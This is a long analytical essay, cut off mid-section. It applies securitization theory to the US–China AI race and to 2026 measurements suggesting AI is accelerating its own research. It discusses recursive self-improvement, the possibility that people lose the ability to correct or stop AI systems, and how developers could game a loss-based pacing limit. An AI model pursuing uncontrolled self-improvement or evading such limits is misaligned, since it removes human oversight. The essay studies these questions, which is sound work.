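# The securitization of AI progress: how the race with China shapes the reading of evidence that AI is accelerating

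## Securitization theory and the evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures, which ordinary rules and debate would not allow. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why governments treat some problems as emergencies and handle others, sometimes deadlier ones, through routine policymaking. They have since applied it to migration, epidemics, climate change and computer networks.

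Artificial intelligence is a newer case. During 2026, leading American AI companies published measurements suggesting that AI is speeding up its own development. The public that received this acceleration evidence was already used to race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country, usually the United States or China, will win. In this framing, faster progress is a reason to hurry, since the loser might never catch up. Other people see the same figures as grounds for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable models improve without stopping development. AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. The two camps disagree less about the figures than about what is in danger, which is the kind of disagreement securitization theory deals with.

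### The Copenhagen School

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is called the Copenhagen School, after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where the work began. Wæver had borrowed its central idea, that some utterances are actions, from the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise," for example, makes a promise. Wæver proposed that "security" works the same way. Whether or not the danger is real, an official who declares a problem a matter of national security is claiming a right to handle it by unusual means.

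In the 1998 account, a speaker describes an existential threat to a referent object (the thing that supposedly needs protection, such as a nation) and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures in response. This is a securitizing move, and it becomes securitization only if the audience accepts it. The audience is the people whose acceptance the speaker needs, such as legislators, officials, voters, and sometimes other governments.

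Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also place issues on a scale from non-political to politicized to securitized. An issue is non-political when the state does not deal with it and nobody makes it a matter of public decision. It is politicized when it is part of public policy and involves spending and debate. It is securitized when the speaker's claim of emergency overrides ordinary procedure. The same issue can sit at different points on the scale in different countries. Religion, for example, is an affair of state in Iran and largely a private matter in the United States.

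The American case for invading Iraq in 2003 has every element. The speakers were President George W. Bush and senior officials. The referent object was the American people, and the existential threat was chemical, biological and perhaps soon nuclear weapons that Saddam Hussein might use or hand to terrorists. In a speech in Cincinnati on October 7, 2002, Bush argued that the country could not wait for final proof, because the proof might be a mushroom cloud. The speech closely follows the plot that Buzan and colleagues describe as typical of such speeches: a mortal danger, a point of no return and a way out.

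Congress accepted the move within days, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. The move failed with a second audience, the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and its allies gave up on a further resolution in March 2003 for lack of support. The exceptional measure was a preventive invasion of a state that had not attacked, without the Council's explicit authorization. During the 1990s, the United States had dealt with Iraq's weapons through sanctions and inspectors, which roughly matches the politicized stage of the scale. But it also bombed Iraqi sites in 1998, so the boundaries between stages are not sharp.

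Before the invasion, Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, while specialists at the Department of Energy thought the same tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. Officials presented the CIA's conclusion to the public, and after the invasion the Iraq Survey Group found no weapons stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. A securitization can therefore succeed on a false claim, and a real danger can go without an emergency response because no audience accepts the warning. Copenhagen scholars study whether audiences accept a warning and leave others to judge whether the threat is real, so anyone who uses their account still has to examine the evidence separately.

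### Audience, routine and expertise

Later scholars thought the original account focused too much on the speech. Thierry Balzacq, in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), treated securitization as persuasion, in which a speaker adapts the claim to what the audience already fears, knows and feels. A warning about weapons of mass destruction meant something different in October 2002 than it would have before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Balzacq also distinguished the formal support of a body that can authorize action, such as a parliament, from the moral support of the wider public. A speaker can have one without the other. Bush had both at home, while Tony Blair won the vote in the House of Commons despite very large street protests.

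In *Security and Immigration* (2002), Didier Bigo argued that police, border agencies, intelligence services and private contractors turn migration into a security problem through their daily work on databases, risk profiles, statistics and budget requests. Nobody has to give a speech or declare an emergency. These professionals have authority because they hold information that outsiders cannot check, and their institutions grow with the list of threats they manage. If Bigo is right, analysts should examine procurement contracts and liaison offices as well as dramatic declarations, or they will miss much of what happens.

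*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), by Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum, applies securitization theory to computer security. Its main case is Estonia in 2007, where floods of junk traffic disabled the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers after the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. Some officials and journalists called it the first cyberwar. Hansen and Nissenbaum found three patterns in how people talk about such threats. In the first, hypersecuritization, people warn that a failed network could bring down the power grid, then finance, then everything else, although nothing of that size has yet happened. The second ties the national threat to everyday experience, so that a citizen with a weak password is treated as a gap in the country's defenses. The third, technification, presents the issue as one that only experts can judge, which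 gives those experts great authority and makes a political choice look like a technical finding.

Technification applies especially to evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, because few legislators can evaluate a training curve. Companies also hold much of the data, and they have a commercial stake in how the public interprets it.

### Recursive self-improvement

The 2026 measurements bear on the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark defined the term strictly in *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They used it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. All the available evidence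 therefore concerns an earlier stage, in which people run the laboratory and AI makes them faster.

A laboratory that goes from one improvement a month to two has sped up once. The process becomes recursive only if the resulting models raise the rate again, by enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. A measurement can establish the first speed-up without showing whether a second will follow.

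Favaro and Clark first cited public tests showing that the length of software task the best models can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long a person would take, had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Their main contribution was data from inside Anthropic. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on the number of lines, regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that the newest model had increased their output fourfold, which the company also thought was somewhat high.

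Anthropic also tests research skill by giving each new model code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number 52.

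In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

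The evidence is thinnest for the skill that matters most for full autonomy, which is choosing what to work on. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge, given the outcome of the session, rated the model's suggestion above the human's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

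Favaro and Clark pointed to another limit, Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole process. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). For example, if AI makes 80% of a laboratory's work ten times faster, overall progress is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, overall progress would be only 5 times as fast. Anthropic had already run into this limit, because its engineers could no longer review code as fast as Claude produced it. The company still thought the most likely future was one of compounding gains rather than a stall, and it considered full recursive self-improvement plausible.

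Not everyone accepted this, as the Scientific American headline *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* shows. Balzacq's point about context also applies, because the report came out amid other security news. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* discusses the report alongside two other events of that month: news that Anthropic had placed engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, and a Commerce Department order to cut off foreign nationals from the company's two newest frontier models.

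### OpenAI's agents and METR's outside estimate

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published comparable data in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent activity for every workday of human labor. Researchers were also running more experiments, but OpenAI noted that its supply of computing had grown too, which makes the cause of the increase unclear. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

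OpenAI followed this on November 18 with another paper. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

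The percentage doubled between March and October, but the tasks were not the same in both months. Researchers choose what to delegate and may have learned to give agents the jobs they do well, so the rise could reflect better delegation as well as better models. Finishing many more tasks also may not speed up progress, because a laboratory can still be waiting on the few that decide whether the next model improves. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights on pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

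METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its assessment of the acceleration, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the increase. Anthropic's own figures from earlier in the year were higher, with an eightfold rise in code per engineer and a fourfold rise in self-estimated output. The three figures cover different months and measure different things, but Amdahl's law would lead one to expect a smaller gain in model improvement than in code or output.

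Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted this evidence because the material could speed up other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

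The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes that dates from 2024. OpenAI's models had roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody attributed that jump to AI agents, because agents were then too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggested that it may have been the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

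Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends the argument some support. The research group found an acceleration on most of its metrics around the time of the shift to reasoning models, but none on a test that allows models five attempts and no outside tools. AI may still have contributed, but a doubled rate at one company is weak evidence of a feedback loop, since a one-time gain from a new training method would look much the same.

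### The fall in pretraining loss

The most striking curve of the autumn came from a different kind of measurement, how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity, the other common measure, is *e* raised to that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

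In November OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the points. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

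"Seven times faster" describes the slope of this one quantity and does not mean that AI research as a whole has sped up sevenfold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), written for Anthropic, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Models learn much of what makes them useful for science and programming in that stage, so leaving it out makes the old trend look slower than it was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, are nearly level by this measure, although the later model is far more capable. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the sample of text is small.

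The break can also be explained simply, without AI doing research. According to the forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its human researchers had accumulated, and then used computing power it previously could not. This is gw's null hypothesis. It fits the start of the drop well but the latest models less well, since OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with part of the pretraining work on GPT-6.2 Astra.

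Broader indices do not show the same break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, summarizes a METR note of December 5 on why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while two composite measures of capability, ECI and MCI, stay on theirs. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they turn longer outputs into better results. The indices also have problems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

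Loss could also become less reliable once limits on developers depend on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to set common limits for developers. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea with reservations and warns that developers could game the measure. For example, a company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable.

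### From a measurement to a decision

On balance, the figures indicate that AI is making research at the leading companies faster, though probably by less than the most quoted multiples suggest, and nobody has yet shown that the gain compounds. Even if the gain were already compounding, it would not follow that anyone should speed up or slow down. That also depends on what is in danger, whether rivals are close behind, and whether one party's restraint would reduce the danger or only move it elsewhere. A speaker whose referent object is the United States can present the seven-fold slope as a measure of what China would gain by arriving first. If the referent object is instead humanity, a move that theorists call macrosecuritization, the speaker can present the same slope as a measure of how little time remains to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI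 system.

The companies' own conclusions depend on premises of this kind. Favaro and Clark thought slowing down would probably be good if it bought time to deal with the consequences, but could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI gave reasons for building an automated researcher, including that it could work on safety, but said these did not make rapid self-improvement an outcome to pursue. It said that choice depended on whether people could keep control and on informed democratic decisions. A count of completed tasks has no bearing on whether a Chinese laboratory would honor a pause, or whether inspectors could tell if it did not.

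## Whether AI has been made a security issue in the United States

Long before the 2026 measurements appeared, American officials were arguing that China would not wait for the United States. By the summer of 2026, leading members of both parties had described AI as a contest the country had to win, but they were less willing to approve exceptional measures. Congress paid for chip factories, but the Senate voted down a ban on state AI laws, and the executive branch mostly used powers it already had. Securitization was therefore partial, and it went furthest in export controls and inside the Pentagon, where people already worked under security rules.

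### The warnings from 2021 to 2026

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and several other members came from technology companies. The commission's *Final Report* of March 2021 has nearly all the elements of a securitizing move. The commissioners wrote that America's technological predominance, "the backbone of its economic and military power," was under threat for the first time since World War II, and that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They also wrote that "advances in AI build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages." The commission was treating self-reinforcing progress as a reason to hurry five years before the companies published data on AI speeding up AI research.

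Schmidt and the vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commission asked for very large sums, though mostly for familiar purposes. It wanted $32 billion a year for nondefense AI research by 2026, about $35 billion for chip manufacturing, a White House technology council led by the vice president, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also recommended better testing of military AI and a public commitment that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and it hoped Russia and China would make the same commitment.

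According to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021), the government had already adopted some recommendations from the commission's earlier reports, fully or in part. In 2022 Congress approved about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry in the CHIPS and Science Act, by 64 votes to 33 in the Senate and 243 to 187 in the House. Many people besides the commissioners had lobbied for the law, which passed after a long and ordinary legislative fight.

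The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which monitors the security implications of trade with China, made a more radical proposal. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The commissioners listed this first among the ten most important of their 32 recommendations, and all twelve voted to approve the report. They wanted multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch and a "DX rating" for AI, the highest priority in a system that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The Pentagon reserves that rating for its most urgent programs. The recommendation did not identify a Chinese AGI program that the United States had to beat.

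Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) describes a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the administration wanted much regulation of AI. But Congress did not create the wartime project that the commission proposed. Legislators could share the commission's view of China without supporting such a project.

In a May 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, and then Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His answer turned a question about loss of control into one about China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) includes the remark among its examples of race framing in the administration. Enslavement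 is an existential threat, but Vance raised it as a possibility and asked for no particular measure, so the remark falls short of a full securitizing move.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the main title *Winning the Race*, begins with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. It promises that victory will bring human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, in that order. President Trump's statement in the plan, reproduced in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*, called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the White House (2025) announcement, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, called winning the race "non-negotiable." This is securitizing language because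 it takes the goal out of ordinary bargaining. But the referent object, the thing to be protected, is a lead in AI, and the plan promises prosperity more often than it warns of destruction.

Some hawks thought the administration had hardly treated China as a threat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, complained that the Action Plan "lacks geopolitical perspective" and mentions China only twice, never in connection with Beijing's political goals. They also pointed out that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 emphasized the economic side of the Chinese challenge, and that the 2026 National Defense Strategy held out the possibility of "a decent peace" with China. Trump's first administration had treated China as one of the main powers trying to revise the world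 order.

The plan's two mentions of China are weaker evidence than the change in the strategies, because the plan also has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and readers would have known who the rival was without seeing its name on every page. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, published on the day of the plan's release, described it as a policy for staying ahead in the race with China and said it framed AI dominance as foundational to national security. The strategies are stronger evidence because a government that expects to live in peace with its rival, and worries mainly about the economy, has not fully presented that rival as a threat to national survival.

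Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, made the most explicit claim about speed and safety. In an AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, he told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation," so he too used acceleration as an argument for haste. The unclassified text mentions adversaries and an enemy but does not name China.

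Hegseth did not define "alignment." Arbel and Tokson, when they quote the sentence, add in brackets that it means alignment between humans and AI. This is close to the usual sense in AI research, where an aligned system does what people intend, and it is probably what Hegseth meant. But he was discussing the rapid deployment of commercial models in the armed forces, not whether to build AI systems that improve themselves. His sentence is not a considered judgment that losing to China would be worse than losing control of such a system.

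### Industrial policy, threat inflation and risk management

Much of this record could be described as industrial policy, in which a government uses subsidies, purchases, tariffs or training to build up an industry. Schmidt and Work did not want "abstract criticism of industrial policy" to delay the spending, and they compared their proposals to the $10 billion that President Dwight Eisenhower and Congress committed to the Interstate Highway System in 1956. Supporters of the highways also cited defense, but the program still went through the usual budgets, votes and disputes over routes.

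A security rationale makes a policy exceptional only if the speaker uses the threat to cut short debate about the policy's costs. The law professors Arbel and Tokson make a similar distinction. They think an American lead in AI is worth having and see chips, data centers and electricity as the way to keep it. They object when describing AI as a race makes deregulation look necessary, so that nobody weighs its costs and benefits as regulators do for drugs, cars and toxic chemicals.

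Threat inflation is the exaggeration of a danger, as with the claims about Iraq's weapons. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, neither of which existed. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024), a literature review, cites these precedents. Critics of the cold war narrative thought that Americans were overestimating a rival again, this time China, and one of them counted 61 notable machine learning models from the United States against 15 from China. That count predates R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first. But even a correct count could not settle whether AI had become a security issue, because that depends on whether an audience accepts it as one. A speaker can also describe China's abilities accurately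 and still ask for powers that the danger does not justify.

Heeks and He also distinguish talk of an "AI race" from talk of an "AI arms race" or an "AI cold war." Only the last two terms present the other country as a threat serious enough to require exceptional measures. By this standard, the Action Plan mostly uses the milder language, but Hegseth's memorandum refers to "the AI arms race."

Risk management is harder to separate from securitization because both deal with serious harm. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a framework that distinguishes three ways of handling an issue. Officials who treat an issue as a threat defend something valuable against direct harm, and may claim a right to act secretly and without constraint. Officials who treat it as a risk look for conditions that could lead to harm, and add precautions and safety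 margins. Officials who treat it as normal politics weigh it against other goods.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count managing risks as a second type of securitization. Under the 1998 definition, it is closer to ordinary regulation, since officials neither claim that survival is at stake nor ask to suspend the rules. Their main example is President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. They compare this to routine requirements in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The comparison is imperfect because Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

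### Two studies of official language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested these distinctions on 25 speech acts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. They labeled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk," "adversary" and "militarization," and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Risk" appeared 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times.

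The language depended heavily on who was speaking. In the National Security Commission's interim report of 2019, "militarization" accounted for 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" for 3.34%. In Biden's order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's text also referred to China 696 times. The share for "militarization" was even higher, at 43.7%, in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security. Two speech acts, including a State Department statement from 2024, had no security language of either kind and belonged to normal politics.

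Most of the scientific and technical statements had a different referent object, humanity as a whole. Exceptions included *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, which presents the United States and the free world as under threat from rivals such as China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attributed the differences between government bodies mainly to their mandates. They noticed that most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but considered this evidence inconclusive.

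Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens the comparison, because a national security commission would use more military vocabulary than a general executive order whatever its members believed about AI. Word frequency also cannot show whether Congress or the public accepted a claim. The sample predates Vance's remark, the Action Plan and Hegseth's memorandum, so it cannot show whether the language of threat became more common afterward.

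Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, arrived at a very different picture of American policy. They mapped the vocabulary of official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, covering 2023 to 2025, as networks in which linked words tend to occur near each other. Their measure of association compares how often two words share a 15-word window with how often they would do so by chance:

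NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] / −log₂ *P*(*x*, *y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The result is 1 if the two words only appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance.

In the American texts, the words most closely associated with "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). The closest word was "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "stability" (0.242) in the Chinese texts. The best-connected American term was "risk," and "education," "employment" and "finance" were among the most influential by another measure. Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments mean different things by the same words, and that the United States treats AI as an engineering system whose risks each sector manages. Guo and Zhang's list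 of 49 prominent American terms does not include "China," "race," "adversary" or "threat."

The list would be strong evidence against securitization if those texts were typical, but Guo and Zhang name only one American executive document, Biden's 2023 order. The most frequent term in their American collection, "automated system," is typical of the Biden administration's guidance on civil rights. The collection also seems small, since "finance" ranks among the most influential terms but appears only six times. Guo and Zhang assumed at the outset that all three governments had securitized AI, but what they found in the American texts looks more like risk management. It also offers little evidence about Trump's second term.

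### Which measures were exceptional

Word counts cannot settle whether AI has been made a security issue, so it is more useful to look at what the government did. A measure was exceptional if officials used the threat to suspend or get around a rule that would otherwise have constrained them. A large budget or an unwise policy does not meet this definition.

The chip export controls come closest among the measures aimed at China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and barred Americans from supporting certain Chinese chip factories without a license. The rules covered both civilian and military buyers, and the department issued them without inviting public comment. But export control law allows the department to skip public comment, and Washington had restricted sales of sensitive technology to communist countries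 since the late 1940s. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, says officials justified the controls by citing the chips' uses in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. On this account, people could support the controls without believing in AGI or in a race toward it.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde argued that when a threat persists, governments build the emergency response into permanent institutions, and officials no longer have to justify it each time. Their example was Dutch sea defenses. Export controls fit this description well, and the United States added AI chips to a long-standing system of exceptional measures.

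Later decisions fit less well with the claim that AI has been made a security issue. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world, two days before companies had to comply. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation." In December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. In the framework that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use, trading off a restriction against sales and revenue is a mark of normal politics. A president who regarded Chinese AI as a threat to national survival would probably not have allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue.

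The Trump administration mostly used ordinary procedures to make permitting faster. On the day it released the Action Plan, Trump ordered agencies to speed up approvals for large data centers, partly by exempting more projects from detailed environmental review. Agencies have long had the power to create such exemptions, and opponents can challenge them in court. Trump had taken a less routine step in January 2025, when he declared a national energy emergency, citing hostile foreign actors and the electricity needs of new technology. The Interior Department then cut some environmental reviews of energy projects from as much as two years to about 28 days. This was a true emergency procedure, but AI was only one of several reasons for it, and oil, gas and coal producers benefited whether or not they supplied a data center.

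The dispute over state AI laws is the best test of whether the audience accepts the security argument. In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson quote lobbyists and advertisements that defended it as necessary to beat China. They also quote Senator Ted Cruz, a leading supporter, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and both Cruz and Schumer voted for removal.

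Senators had many reasons for that vote, including protecting children and states' rights, so it was not simply a vote on the race with China. But it shows that a legislator can accept the race framing and still reject a measure that others use it to defend. In Balzacq's terms, those who invoked the race had moral support for it but could not get formal support for this measure.

Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to find ways of withholding some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. Federal law often overrides state law, but it is less usual for a president to pursue that goal by executive order after the Senate has rejected it almost unanimously. An executive order cannot cancel a state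 law, so the administration still had to persuade judges.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is a large science program, less exceptional than his comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests. His order likened the two in urgency and ambition and told the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science, using the national laboratories' supercomputers and federal data. The Genesis Mission is public and depends on money that Congress appropriates, whereas the Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion in secret, and most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for. Hegseth planned to use the Genesis Mission's platform for military work, but national laboratories have done military research since the 1940s.

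Exceptional treatment is easiest to find inside the Pentagon. Hegseth instructed officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war." He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, but it could waive only requirements not set by statute, which limits how far the exception went. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers." In a speech that month, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress." Securitization theory fits this case awkwardly, because Hegseth was addressing subordinates, who had to carry out his instructions whether or not he had convinced them.

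Bigo's account of security as daily professional work fits this part of the record better. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast AI was being deployed, and budget reviews for exercises that did not make meaningful use of it. Anyone who refused to share data would have to justify the refusal in writing within seven days. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, argue that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI, including plans to run the commercial model Grok on classified networks, changes who has authority to make decisions. Such rules can outlast the speech that introduced them, because officers' budgets and evaluations come to depend on them.

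Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use." Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk and turning to other vendors, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Procurement law defines that risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage or subvert a system, but Anthropic was an American supplier in a dispute over contract terms. Of all the measures before September 2026, the designation was the clearest case of officials using a security power outside its usual purpose.

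On June 5, 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells security agencies to adopt AI faster and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict the government's use of their products. Two former officials assess it separately in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, and neither describes a state of emergency. Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, with testing before deployment and monitoring afterward. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, finds "more continuity than change" from the Biden policy it replaced, including the principle that human commanders remain accountable for the use of AI. He is less sure that anyone will trust this White House to apply it.

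## The argument that accelerating AI is a reason to go faster

Pete Hegseth told American commanders in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, but he did not explain why. Other people have tried to, including some who take loss of control seriously. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. Once AI systems can improve themselves, a small lead will grow into a decisive one.
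2. A rival, which in practice means China, could get there first.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than the danger that haste adds.
4. Going faster improves the odds of winning.

If all four premises are true, evidence of acceleration is a reason to speed up. The evidence bears mostly on the first. A country loses little by spending a few months on testing or debate if AI will not improve itself for another twenty years, but if self-improvement is starting now, those months could determine who stays ahead for good.

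### Aschenbrenner's essay and Anthropic's scenarios

This form of the argument goes back to *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. An American-led coalition, with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI systems would do decades of military research in a few years. If those systems also took over AI research and set off an "intelligence explosion," a rapid series of self-improvements, a lead of months might be enough.

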